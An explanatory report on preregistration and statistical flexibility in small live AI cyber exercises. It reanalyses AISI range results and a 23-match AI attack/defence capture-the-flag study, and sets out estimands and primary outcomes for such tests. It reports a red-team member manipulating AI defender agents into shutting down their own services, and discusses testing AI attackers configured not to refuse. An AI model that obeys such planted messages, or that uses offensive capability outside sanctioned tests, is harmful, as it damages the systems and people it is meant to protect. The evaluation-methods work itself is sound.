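# Preregistration and analysis flexibility in small AI cyber exercises

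## Live AI cyber exercises and why small results are easy to bend

A live cyber exercise is a timed contest on a real or simulated network in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) act at the same time. Organisers build the network, set the rules and keep score. AI systems now compete in some of these events, and the results are evidence of how well an AI can attack or defend a network against active opponents. But there are few results, so conclusions can depend on choices the analyst makes after seeing them, such as what to count as a success or which attempts to leave out. The usual remedy is preregistration, which means fixing those choices in writing beforehand.

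### How an exercise works and why evaluators want one

The US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is a good example of the format. Student blue teams take over a simulated company network that is already under attack. According to Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), they have to detect and respond to threats, keep services such as email and web servers running, and complete "injects", which are business tasks that arrive during the attack. A blue team loses points when the red team gets into its machines and steals data. Scoring takes a lot of human labour. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, Qweary (2026), a red-team member at the western regional final, describes one group of organisers who built the network, another who delivered the injects and judged the answers, and two more who ran scoring and logistics.

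Most tests of AI hacking ability have no such opposition. An evaluator typically puts an AI agent on a range, a network built for exercises or tests, and records how far it gets in each attempt, or run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses ranges of this kind. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explained in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling and did not penalize a model for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could attack a well-defended system. In July AISI still listed the same gaps.

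In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that useful assessments will probably need active defenders. They warned that assessments with active defenders cost far more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Anthropic said in 2025 that it entered its Claude models in competitions because these provide human teams to compare against, opponents who adapt and unfamiliar problems, and leave too little time to improve the model once the competition has started.

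### One rank per event

Live AI cyber exercises produce little data, as the 2026 collegiate season shows. At the western regional final in March, an all-AI blue team of 30 to 40 Claude agents finished fifth of nine, ahead of four of the eight student teams. According to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), an AI team of up to 32 agents finished seventh of eleven at the national final in April, ahead of four of the ten student teams, all of which had won regional contests. The two events produced one rank each, and each event took two days and around 30 red-team members.

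The scoreboard holds many more numbers than that because it logs many services over two days. But those numbers all come from one network under one set of attackers, and a single early break-in can lower dozens of them together. There are few matches, meaning contests between a given attacker and a given defender. Even a data set assembled to study them may hold only 23.

The matches also differ. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) reports that the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each blue team at the national final, so no two teams faced the same opposition. The AI team drew two security veterans who used an AI coding agent heavily, and its seventh place depended partly on them. At the regional final, the AI team had no control panel, thermal printer or camera to look after, because its set-up did not support physical connections.

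Adding results from the previous year makes the comparison worse. Claude placed 10th of 28 in the western qualifier in February 2025 and 6th of 9 in the regional final that March. But Anthropic noted that in the qualifier the attackers went easier on Claude and its own researchers mistakenly gave it an outdated tool. Claude had better tools in the final. To say whether AI defenders improved between 2025 and 2026, an analyst has to decide which of these four results are comparable, and no choice is obviously correct.

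### Ten runs against ten

AISI's results on the cyber range "The Last Ones" are simpler. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI published these counts without testing the difference between them, and ten attempts per model are too few to establish that the first model is twice as good.

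Suppose instead that the two models are equally good at this range. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded, and under that assumption luck determined which nine. There are 167,960 ways to pick nine runs out of twenty, and in 62,120 of them, a proportion of 0.37, the successes split at least as unevenly as six to three, in one direction or the other. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and 0.37 is its two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. It is often misread as the probability that the models are equally good.

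By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. If the analyst fixed the test in advance, the 0.05 threshold produces false positives in at most one in twenty comparisons where there is no real difference.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty in the units of the measurement. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in at least about 95% of repeated experiments. For 6 successes in 10, the exact interval runs from 26% to 88%, and for 3 in 10, from 7% to 65%. The observed gap between the two success rates is 30 percentage points, and a standard method (Newcombe's) gives a 95% interval from 12 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's.

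None of this is evidence that the models are equal. If the true success rates were exactly 60% and 30%, ten runs each would produce a significant Fisher test only about 12% of the time. Ten runs are simply too few to tell these cases apart, and the p-value is correspondingly easy to move:

| Successes in 10 runs each | Results changed | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 (as reported) | none | 0.37 |
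| 7 and 3 | one | 0.18 |
| 6 and 4 | one | 0.66 |
| 7 and 2 | two | 0.07 |
| 5 and 4 | two | 1.00 |
| 8 and 2 | three | 0.02 |

Depending on their direction, changes to two results can leave the comparison showing no difference at all or bring it to the edge of significance. Such changes happen without anyone inventing data. If a run stalls because a server crashed, somebody has to decide whether to count it as a failure or exclude it. Somebody also has to decide how to score a run that reaches the last step as the budget runs out.

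The choice of model version matters as much. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who had planned to compare "Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5" could easily justify using the newer version (6 against 3, p = 0.37), the older one (3 against 3, p = 1.00), or both together (9 of 20 against 3 of 10, p = 0.69).

### Flexibility without cheating

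Analysis flexibility, also known as researcher degrees of freedom, is the freedom to choose among defensible ways of collecting, scoring and analysing data. The crude way to exploit it is p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting only that analysis.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that flexible analysis can make a p-value misleading even when the researcher runs only one test. Write *y* for the data and φ for all the choices that turn data into a test, which include how to code cases, which ones to exclude and which comparison to make. In a preregistered analysis, φ is fixed in advance and the researcher computes T(*y*; φ). A researcher on a fishing expedition computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Most researchers would deny doing this, and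 Gelman and Loken are inclined to believe them. The ordinary case lies between these two. The researcher runs one test, T(*y*; φ(*y*)), but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently. Those unrun tests matter because the p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. Gelman and Loken add that the problem is worst where effects are small, samples are small and measurements are noisy.

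The 2026 western regional final produced several results that an analyst could choose as the headline. Qweary reports that the AI team fell behind most of the student teams on keeping services up and on points lost to attackers. He also says it submitted more responses to injects, the business tasks, than (he believes) all the other blue teams combined, and that the organisers judged over half of them nonsensical, hallucinated or incomplete. It ranked exactly in the middle overall. There is a sensible reason to choose each result, since keeping services up is a defender's job, automation should help with business tasks, and the overall rank is the measure the organisers intended. The danger is that the analyst comes up with the reason after seeing the scores.

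Decisions about what to exclude also allow more than one defensible choice. On the second day, a red-team member sent the AI team a message suggesting that some of its own services and files were compromised. After a router failure, the agents began shutting down services they had just restored, and lost a good deal of time before they recovered. That lost time could arguably count towards the score, because deceiving the defender is a normal part of an attack, or be excluded, because the message came through a channel that the organisers had opened only during the event. This is a disagreement about what the exercise was measuring, and it needs to be settled before anybody knows which choice would give the AI a better result.

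A related fault is hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing), in which researchers notice a pattern and then present it as the prediction they had set out to test. An example would be seeing the inject counts and then writing that the event had tested "whether AI defenders outproduce humans on business tasks". It is fine to notice the pattern, but testing it requires new data.

### What the flexibility is worth

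In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used a simulation to measure how much flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate. They generated random data for groups of 20 observations, all from the same normal distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive. They then allowed some common liberties in the analysis and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses reached p < 0.05, using 15,000 simulated samples for each situation. The right-hand column below gives the counterpart of each liberty in a live exercise.

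| What the researcher may do | False positives | Counterpart in an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Uptime, injects, or a combined score |
| Test at 20 per group, then add 10 more per group if not significant | 7.7% | Extra runs after a look at the results |
| Adjust for a background variable, or not | 11.7% | Allowing for the attackers' experience |
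| Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend | 12.6% | Leaving out one of three AI set-ups |
| The first two together | 14.4% | |
| The first three together | 30.9% | |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

Each liberty alone raises the false-positive rate to between 1.5 and 2.5 times the nominal 5%, and together they make a false finding more likely than not. Through peeking alone, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after each new one per group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time.

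These percentages do not carry over directly to a cyber exercise. Simmons and colleagues simulated continuous measurements and mostly used t-tests, whereas a count of successes in ten runs can change only in whole steps. With such small counts, Fisher's test produces fewer false positives than the nominal 5%. If two models both succeed half the time, comparing ten runs of each gives p < 0.05 only about 1.3% of the time, so flexibility has a lower false-positive rate to inflate. The 60.7% is also the rate for a researcher who tries every option. A researcher who follows one path through the choices, guided by the data, would have a lower rate, and how much lower depends on how strongly the data guide the choices. Still, the simulation allowed only modest liberties, and an exercise offers more. Simmons and colleagues also asked for at least 20 observations per group unless the cost of collecting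 them gave a compelling reason for fewer, an exception that organisers of live exercises will nearly always need.

### Scarce matches and cheap configurations

To preregister a study, researchers deposit a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone has seen the data. They may still run other analyses, but readers can tell which were confirmatory (fixed beforehand) and which were exploratory (suggested by the data).

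Live AI exercises need preregistration more than most research does, for two reasons. The first is that matches are hard to repeat. In psychology, another laboratory can test a doubtful finding on a fresh sample, and a software engineer can rerun a benchmark overnight. Repeating a collegiate final would mean reassembling some thirty attackers, the organisers and the student teams, and the attackers would already know how the AI team behaves. A conclusion that depended on a lucky choice of analysis may therefore go unchecked until the next event a year later, when the models will have changed.

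The second is the AI entrant, which is an agent configuration: the model version, prompts, tools, surrounding software and budget taken together. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, compares research fields by how much one more variation costs and how many defensible variations exist. Experiments on people allow many variations, but each is expensive. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun but offer fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are cheap and leave nearly every choice open, and the variations that a team tried and dropped usually don't appear in the published paper. To illustrate this, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

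Her estimate of "seconds and pennies" is for short behavioural questions. A cyber run costs more, since AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) for a single attempt on its ranges. AISI still made ten attempts per model, whereas organisers don't repeat a national final ten times.

A team can reasonably try many agent configurations on practice ranges before a match, because entering one of them in a competition puts it to a fresh test. This is roughly what Anthropic means when it says that competitions force an honest snapshot of the model. But a rank earned by the best of twenty configurations applies to that configuration, and may be a poor guide to how the model would perform with someone else's prompts. If a developer enters two teams, as Anthropic did at the 2026 western qualifier, reporting only the better placing would overstate what either could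 be expected to achieve. The configuration can also change during the contest. Between the two days of the national final, Qweary used the first day's data to revise the prompts of his attacking agents, so the blue team faced a different configuration on the second day. A record that fixed only the outcome and the statistical test would not show how the configuration was chosen or whether it changed.

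## One set of 23 matches analysed in several ways

An organiser can test whether an AI system is better at attacking or defending by having the same model do both in the same match. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) did this in 23 matches. They found a significant advantage for defence under one definition of success and no significant difference under two stricter ones. They also printed the outcome of every match, so anyone can redo the analysis with other definitions and tests. The results then vary considerably more than the published ones do.

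### Fifteen minutes on identical machines

The matches were attack/defence capture-the-flag contests. Two teams each receive an identical machine with security flaws, and must break into the opponent's copy while protecting their own. The flags are files that an attacker retrieves to prove a break-in. An attacker needs only an ordinary account to retrieve a user flag, but full administrator rights to retrieve a root flag.

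Balassone and colleagues used Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform, which picked a Linux machine at random for each 15-minute match. Both teams ran CAI, an open-source framework for AI security agents from Alias Robotics, a company with which Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent working at the same time, and all four agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. With two teams per match, the 23 matches produced 46 team deployments, each with one attempt at attack and one at defence.

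The platform's scores were little help with the question. A team could earn up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for availability, which measures how well its services stayed up under regular checks. Twelve matches ended in draws, most often at 200 points each with no flag taken, and only three of the eleven wins came from capturing flags. Knowing which team won was also little help, because both teams were the same AI.

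The researchers therefore used the agents' logs to record whether the attacker in each deployment gained initial access and whether the defender patched at least one vulnerability. Initial access meant a shell (a command line), a logged-in session or the ability to run code on the opponent's machine. Attackers gained access in 13 of 46 deployments (28.3%) and defenders patched at least one vulnerability in 25 (54.3%). Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.0193 for the difference.

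They then applied two stricter definitions of successful defence. "Operational defence" required a patch and all 200 availability points. Eleven deployments (23.9%) met this standard, compared with 13 accesses (p = 0.81). "Complete defence" also required that the opponent never got in, and seven deployments (15.2%) met it (p = 0.21). Balassone and colleagues concluded that the defenders' advantage disappears under realistic constraints, and that the effectiveness of defence depends on how one defines success.

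### The same matches, recalculated

The next table shows those three comparisons alongside others from the same match results. Rows labelled "published" are findings of Balassone and colleagues, and the rest are new calculations from their match-by-match results. The test is Fisher's unless another is listed in the row.

| Comparison | Attack | Defence | Two-sided p | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
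| Access against patching | 13 of 46 | 25 of 46 | 0.019 | published |
| Access against patching with full availability | 13 of 46 | 11 of 46 | 0.81 | published |
| Access against patching with full availability and no breach | 13 of 46 | 7 of 46 | 0.21 | published |
| Access against patching with at least 170 availability points | 13 of 46 | 14 of 46 | 1.00 | recalculated |
| Access against no breach (McNemar's test) | 13 of 46 | 33 of 46 | 0.005 | recalculated |
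| Access against no breach with full availability (McNemar's test) | 13 of 46 | 18 of 46 | 0.47 | recalculated |
| User flag against patching with full availability | 6 of 46 | 11 of 46 | 0.28 | recalculated |
| Access against patching, paired (McNemar's test) | 5 pairs | 17 pairs | 0.017 | recalculated |
| Access against patching, by match (sign test) | 4 matches | 10 matches | 0.18 | recalculated |
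| Access against patching, by match (sign-flip test) | 13 of 46 | 25 of 46 | 0.049 | recalculated |
| Access against patching, by machine (sign-flip test) | 13 of 46 | 25 of 46 | 0.13 | recalculated |
| Access against patching, first match on each machine only | 13 of 38 | 18 of 38 | 0.35 | recalculated |

These alternatives were picked by hand, whereas a multiverse analysis would run every defensible combination of choices, but they show two separate problems. The upper rows change what counts as success, which changes both the size and the direction of the gap. The lower rows keep the original comparison and change only how the test treats matches that resemble each other, and the p-value is above or below 0.05 depending on that choice.

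### What counts as a successful defence

Balassone and colleagues applied the strict standard of full availability even where the defender caused an outage and then repaired it, or where the fault had nothing to do with the patch, such as a broken remote-login setting. Three defenders who had patched a flaw finished with 171 or 175 points out of 200. If a security manager would accept a brief interruption in return for a fixed vulnerability, those three count as successes. That changes the published result of 13 to 11 in favour of attack to 14 to 13 in favour of defence. A cut-off of 140 points gives defence 18 successes, and a cut-off of 100 gives 21. Neither 13 to 11 nor 14 to 13 is evidence of a real difference, but a headline about which side "came out ahead" would change with the cut-off.

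The availability score also reflects more than damage from patching. Of the 25 deployments with a patch, 14 lost availability points, but so did 7 of the 21 without one. On a machine called Anglicus, nobody patched anything and nobody broke in, yet the two teams finished with 0 and 40 points. The researchers noted that defending agents often changed settings that were not vulnerable, which may have happened there.

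Owners of a network might care less about patches than about whether anyone got in. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, so defence wins easily by that measure. But a machine may have gone unbreached because its attacker was incompetent, and defenders had patched only 17 of the 33. Patched machines were breached slightly more often (8 of 25) than unpatched ones (5 of 21). Patching may still have helped, because some patches came after the break-in, and a flaw that a defender finds quickly is probably one that an attacker finds quickly too. Still, patching a vulnerability and keeping the attacker out are quite different measures of defence in these matches.

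Balassone and colleagues tightened the definition of defence in two steps but kept the same definition of attack. The attackers' instructions listed four objectives: gain access, find the user flag, gain administrator rights and find the root flag. Only the first counted towards the comparison. Attackers captured a user flag in 6 deployments and a root flag in 1. If attack success means taking at least the user flag, defence is ahead on all three published definitions of defence, with 25, 11 and 7 successes against 6, although only the first gap is statistically significant. Tightening only one side's definition needs a justification. One argument for still counting access as success is that 15 minutes is very short for a complete attack and a real intruder can do harm without a flag, but a critic could answer that the time limit hampers defenders too.

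Even the count of 13 accesses involves judgement. In one match, on a machine called Opera, the published log excerpt shows the attacker using a flaw in the web application to read files on the opponent's server, but its attempts to run commands returned errors. Whether this meets the written definition of access is debatable, and the rest of the log may contain more. Reclassifying this one attack as a failure lowers accesses to 12 and raises complete defences to 8, because the defender had patched its machine and kept all its availability points. The p-value for the comparison between accesses and complete defences then rises from 0.21 to 0.45.

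### How many independent results there are

Fisher's test assumes that the results being compared are independent, but these are not, because each team both attacks and defends on identical machines in the same 15 minutes. Balassone and colleagues knew this but still used the test, arguing that treating paired results as independent is conservative, so a proper paired analysis could only strengthen any significant finding.

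McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. In 17 deployments the team patched a flaw but did not gain access, and in 5 it gained access but did not patch. If the two kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.017. Pairing each attacker with the defender it faced, instead of the defender on its own team, happens to give the same 17-to-5 split.

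The argument that ignoring pairs is conservative holds for this comparison, but only just (p = 0.017 with the pairs, 0.019 without). It holds when the two outcomes in a pair tend to occur together, and here they barely do: 8 teams managed both, where chance alone would predict about 7. When one outcome makes the other less likely, ignoring the pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This happens with complete defence, because a successful attack rules it out by definition. A paired test of 13 accesses against 7 complete defences gives p = 0.26, where Fisher's test gave 0.21. The argument therefore fails as a general rule, although neither result is significant and no conclusion changes.

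The dependence between the two teams in a match is more serious. Both teams patched something in 9 matches, neither did in 7, and only one did in the remaining 7. The two teams had the same result in 16 of 23 matches, whereas unrelated teams with the same success rates would have had the same result in 11 or 12. This is probably because some machines have flaws this agent finds easily and others do not. The second team's result on a machine then partly repeats the first's, so 46 deployments contain less information than 46 independent trials would, and McNemar's test on 46 pairs does not correct for this.

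One remedy is to take the match as the unit and score each one as patches minus accesses. Defence led in 10 matches, attack led in 4, and 9 were level. If a fair coin decided each of the 14 matches with a leader, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would be 0.18 (sign test). But this test ignores the size of the leads. Six of the ten defensive leads were by two, while all four attacking leads were by one.

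A sign-flip permutation test takes the size of each lead into account. Its null hypothesis is that each lead was equally likely to have gone to either side. There are 16,384 ways to assign the 14 leads, and in 800 of them the total is at least as far from zero as the observed 12, which gives p = 0.049. This is just below the conventional threshold, while the p-value from the previous test is well above it. Both tests respect the structure of the matches, and an analyst could defend either.

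Balassone and colleagues wrote that they used 20 distinct machines and repeated three, but their list of matches appears to contain 19, with Juggler, Circus, Opera and Illogical each used twice. In the second matches on these four machines, defenders patched in 7 of 8 deployments and attackers never gained access. Defence leads by 12 successes overall, and 7 of those come from these four matches. Without them, defence leads by 18 to 13 out of 38 (p = 0.35). Dropping the first match on each repeated machine instead gives 18 to 11 (p = 0.16). Keeping every match, pooling the results for each machine and running a sign-flip test with machines as the units gives p = 0.13.

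Which analysis is right depends on what the result is meant to describe. If the claim is about how these agents perform on this platform's pool of machines, there is no reason to drop a repeat, because the platform drafted machines at random. If the claim is about AI attack and defence in general, two matches on Illogical are closer to one piece of evidence than to two, and the analysis by machine is better. Balassone and colleagues asked about AI attack and defence in general. On that reading, their one significant result is weaker than it looks from the published p-value.

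### No significant difference is not equality

Balassone and colleagues said the two constrained comparisons indicated "near-parity under pressure". A p-value of 0.81 cannot support that, just as the p-value of 0.37 from AISI's ten runs of each model could not show that the two models were equally good.

The published confidence intervals show more clearly what the data can exclude. For access against patching with full availability, attack was ahead by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −13.6 to +22.3, so the matches are compatible with anything from a defensive lead of 13 points to an attacking lead of 22. For complete defence, the interval runs from −3.6 to +29.7. Nearly all of that range favours attackers, so if anything it supports the attacker advantage that the researchers set out to challenge. Both intervals assume that the 46 deployments are independent, and allowing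 for the resemblance between teams in the same match might well widen them.

To show that two rates are about equal, an analyst has to state beforehand the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside that margin. If the margin were ten points either way, 23 matches would be too few. At success rates near those observed, getting an interval that narrow would take about 150 deployments, or 75 matches, even if the two observed rates were identical and every deployment were independent.

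These numbers also don't establish that the agents were equally good at attack and defence. The defending agent began with an administrator's login to its own machine, while the attacking agent had only a network address. The defender needed to fix one flaw, however many the machine had, and the platform did not list them. A system equally good at both tasks would not necessarily succeed at them equally often. The same agents would produce different gaps on a machine with one obscure flaw and a machine with ten obvious ones. The researchers' phrase "identical conditions" is accurate for the machine and the clock, but not for the agents' starting points.

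This limits what the study can add to the debate over whether advanced AI favours attackers. Other researchers had claimed that it does because an attacker needs only one working exploit, can fail many times and try again, and faces organisations that are slow to install patches. A 15-minute match on a small machine, where the defender can apply a patch at once, does not test most of this. Balassone and colleagues acknowledged that slow patching does not carry over to their setting, and said they did not claim that their findings hold in all operational contexts. The model is also dated, and an access rate of 28% is probably a poor guide to newer agents, since Sperisen and colleagues suggested in 2026 that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation.

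A more modest but useful finding still holds. More than half of the deployments that patched a flaw also lost availability points, so a test that rewarded patches and ignored downtime would have scored this agent too highly. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing the agent with attackers.

### What they disclosed and what a registered plan would add

These recalculations are possible only because Balassone and colleagues published the result of each match. Without those results, few readers could have discovered how much the findings depend on four repeated machines. They also reported all three levels of defence, when they could have reported only the significant one. They disclosed that people had to redirect the agents, which did not always follow the guidance, and that the attackers had trouble with a common tool for opening remote shells. They say they were limited to 23 matches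 because Hack The Box closed the Battlegrounds service in June 2025. Stopping because of a closure is much less likely to bias the findings than stopping at a point researchers choose after seeing the results.

They were also open about the exploratory part of the paper, which sorts results by type of vulnerability and attack technique. They called it post hoc and warned that they had not corrected for making many comparisons. They were less careful in the discussion, where they wrote that the agents struggled with database attacks and that defenders detected every SQL injection flaw (a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query). The first claim rests on 0 successes in 4 attempts, for which their own interval reaches 49%. The second rests on 4 detections out of 4, which is hard to reconcile with the match results. The appendix lists the SQL injection weakness for only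 one match, on a machine called Police, and neither team detected a vulnerability in that match.

Balassone and colleagues wrote that they had finalised the statistical analysis plan before collecting data. They may well have done so, but the paper gives no link to a registered copy, and a web search finds no public registration. Without a dated document, readers cannot tell which result the plan put first. The paper's hypothesis concerns access and patching, which would make p = 0.019 the main result. In the conclusion, however, the researchers give most weight to the constrained comparisons and describe the original criterion as unrealistic. All three comparisons were planned if the plan already contained the constraints, but if the researchers added the constraints after seeing the first result, the two comparisons that support the paper's main message are exploratory. A registered plan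 would also have shown whether they chose Fisher's test for paired data before seeing the results.

The platform's match numbers run from 18865 to 18889, with 18869 and 18870 missing. Those two may simply have been other people's matches. A plan that said which matches to include, together with a log of every match played, would also have settled this smaller question.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), the later version for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes stronger claims and gives less detail. It says its results "decisively challenge" claims that AI favours attackers, and calls those claims empirically unfounded. It uses the same 23 matches but leaves out the match-by-match results, the intervals for the differences and the warning about uncorrected comparisons. It defines initial access more narrowly, as shell access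 alone, yet reports the same 13 successes. It also gives 13 of 46 as the access figure for each team separately, although the match results show 8 for one team and 5 for the other. A reader with only this version could not find the source of that mistake or run most of the recalculations above.

Alias Robotics' product page *Attack & Defense CTF Benchmarks* cites "peer-reviewed research" for 54.3% patching success and 28.3% initial access, but omits both comparisons in which the difference disappeared.

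## Fixing the question, the primary outcome and the scoring

Balassone and colleagues got different results from three definitions of defence, because the question of whether AI is better at attacking or defending doesn't define either. "Can the AI break in?" is just as open, since it doesn't specify the AI set-up, the defenders, the target, the time limit, or what to record if the defenders unplug the server.

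### Turning a question into an estimand

Drug trials have the same problem, and regulators have a standard way of dealing with it. The International Council for Harmonisation's (ICH) *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually called E9(R1), recommends that planners define an estimand, the exact quantity the study will estimate, before they design a trial. It also warns against letting the available data or a method of analysis determine the question. Regulators in Europe, the United States and China have adopted the guideline.

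ICH defines an estimand by four parts: the treatment and any alternative to it, the patient population, the variable measured for each patient, and a summary of that variable across the population.

In a live exercise, the treatment is the agent configuration. The claim being tested determines whether the treatment has to be compared with an alternative. A claim that the agent is better than a human red team requires a human red team that attacks comparable blue teams. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) instead compares an AI attacker's success on the same networks with and without AI defenders, which measures how much the defenders help. A claim that the agent breaches more than half of blue teams requires no alternative, but the answer then depends heavily on how hard the network is to attack, so the estimand has to specify the network.

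The population is all the blue teams that the claim covers. Twenty matches against one student team would mostly measure how well the AI does against that team. The variable is the outcome of each match, and the summary might be the proportion of matches with a breach or the median time to reach a target.

Patients in clinical trials may stop taking the drug, add another one, or die. ICH calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. In a cyber exercise, the model may refuse to continue, the operator may give it a hint, or the defenders may disconnect the target. These events need rules, as do crashes, faults and cheating. ICH lists five ways to handle intercurrent events, and each corresponds to a different question.

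| Strategy | In a drug trial | In a live exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not the event occurred | Keep a match in which the model refused, with whatever result it produced |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the event had not occurred | Estimate what the agent would have achieved without the refusal |
| Composite | Make the event part of the outcome | Count a disconnected server as "no breach" |
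| While on treatment | Use results up to the event | Record the furthest stage reached before the defenders noticed |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would (or would not) have the event | Study only blue teams that would never disconnect the server |

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) object to parts of this list in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data, not what to estimate. They also point out that some hypothetical strategies assume interventions that could never take place, and that nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum in the real world. For example, an organiser cannot know which blue teams would have stayed connected under an attack they never faced.

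Hernán and colleagues also object that E9(R1) has planners consider the events before they have fully specified the treatment. They would first write the protocol of the trial that would answer the question. Writing the protocol first suits exercises well. If the protocol allows the operator to restart the agent twice, two restarts are part of the treatment and need no special rule, but a third is a departure from it.

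Suppose an organiser can recruit twelve blue teams and wants to know whether an AI attacker would breach such teams more often than not. A full estimand might look like this:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Treatment | One dated model version with archived prompts, tools and surrounding software, a budget of 100 million tokens, and an operator who may restart it twice but may not advise it |
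| Alternative | None, because the claim concerns a fixed rate of 50% |
| Population | Blue teams of five people who work in security operations, defending the organiser's standard 40-machine network after one hour of preparation |
| Variable | Whether the attacker retrieves a marked payroll record within eight hours |
| If the model refuses | The match continues, and counts as "no breach" if the attacker never retrieves the record |
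| If the defenders eject the attacker | It may try again until time runs out |
| If the defenders disconnect the payroll server | "No breach" unless the attacker already has the record; the organiser reports the downtime separately |
| Summary | The proportion of matches with a breach |

Some of these choices are debatable. Counting a refusal against the AI makes sense if the claim is about a product as its developer sells it. A government worried about a stolen model with its safeguards removed would want to know what the AI could do if it did not refuse, and should test a configuration that does not refuse rather than guess from one that does. Counting disconnection as a successful defence would be wrong for a hospital, where the shutdown may do more harm than the theft. The organiser has to choose one version for the main claim, and can list others as secondary.

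### Choosing the primary outcome

The variable in the estimand is also the primary outcome, the single result named in advance as the basis for the main claim. Organisers of live exercises usually have several outcomes to choose from.

Breach or no breach is the easiest primary outcome to explain, and it leaves the least room for later choices once the plan defines a breach. But it loses information, because an attacker stopped one step from the payroll record gets the same result as one that never found the network. If the AI breaches every blue team or none, this outcome cannot show which configuration is better.

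The furthest stage reached keeps some of that information, and is useful when few attackers finish. AISI's 32-step range can be scored this way. But the number of steps depends on how the designers divided the attack, and an average counts moving from step 3 to step 4 the same as moving from step 30 to step 31. An attacker may also find a shortcut that skips ten steps. Unless the plan covers these cases, the analyst can later choose among the average, the median and the share of runs past some milestone, and can also pick the milestone.

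Time to objective separates a 20-minute break-in from a seven-hour one, which matters to defenders who need time to respond. But a match without a breach has no time to record. Suppose one attacker breaches three of ten blue teams, taking an hour on average, and another breaches nine of ten, taking three hours on average. An analyst who averages only the successes will conclude that the weaker attacker is faster. ICH warns against the medical equivalent, judging a life-saving treatment only by an average among the survivors. The plan should therefore keep unsuccessful matches in the analysis as "longer than eight hours".

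Time to detection measures the defenders' performance, and its start and end need precise definitions. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which pits AI attackers imitating five hacking groups against an AI defender, measures it from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. Those three events could be hours apart, since software often logs an intrusion that nobody notices until later. An attacker that does almost nothing may stay undetected for the whole match, so a long time to detection is impressive only if the attack succeeds.

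Scoring by points leaves the most room for later choice, because somebody has to decide what earns points, how many, what loses them, and whether two similar achievements count twice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour capture-the-flag event with 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points according to difficulty, so one hard challenge was worth slightly more than three easy ones. The best of twelve agent configurations scored 4,900 out of 7,700, which would have placed it second among the top ten human teams. That rank depends on the three point values and on reporting the best of the twelve configurations.

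Adding up different kinds of achievement can also hide a disagreement about what matters. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) scores defenders by the sum of attack cost and defence cost. Over 134 episodes, an agent called Vejde had the lowest average attack cost and the highest average defence cost, while a more cautious variant had the best total. Which agent defends better depends on how much an organisation minds disruption, but the total reflects only one weighting of the two costs.

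*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a single primary outcome, or a preregistered composite with a justification for its weights. The guidelines are for trials that randomly give people access to AI, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, but this advice is easy to apply to small cyber exercises. For most of these, whether a breach occurred is probably the best primary outcome, with stages and times as secondary outcomes. If practice runs suggest that nearly every match will end the same way, the furthest stage reached is a better choice, provided that the plan lists the stages and the method for summarising them.

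### A breach definition that two judges would apply alike

"Gains access" is a poor definition, as the disputed attack on the Opera machine showed. A better one specifies the act, the target, the time limit and the evidence.

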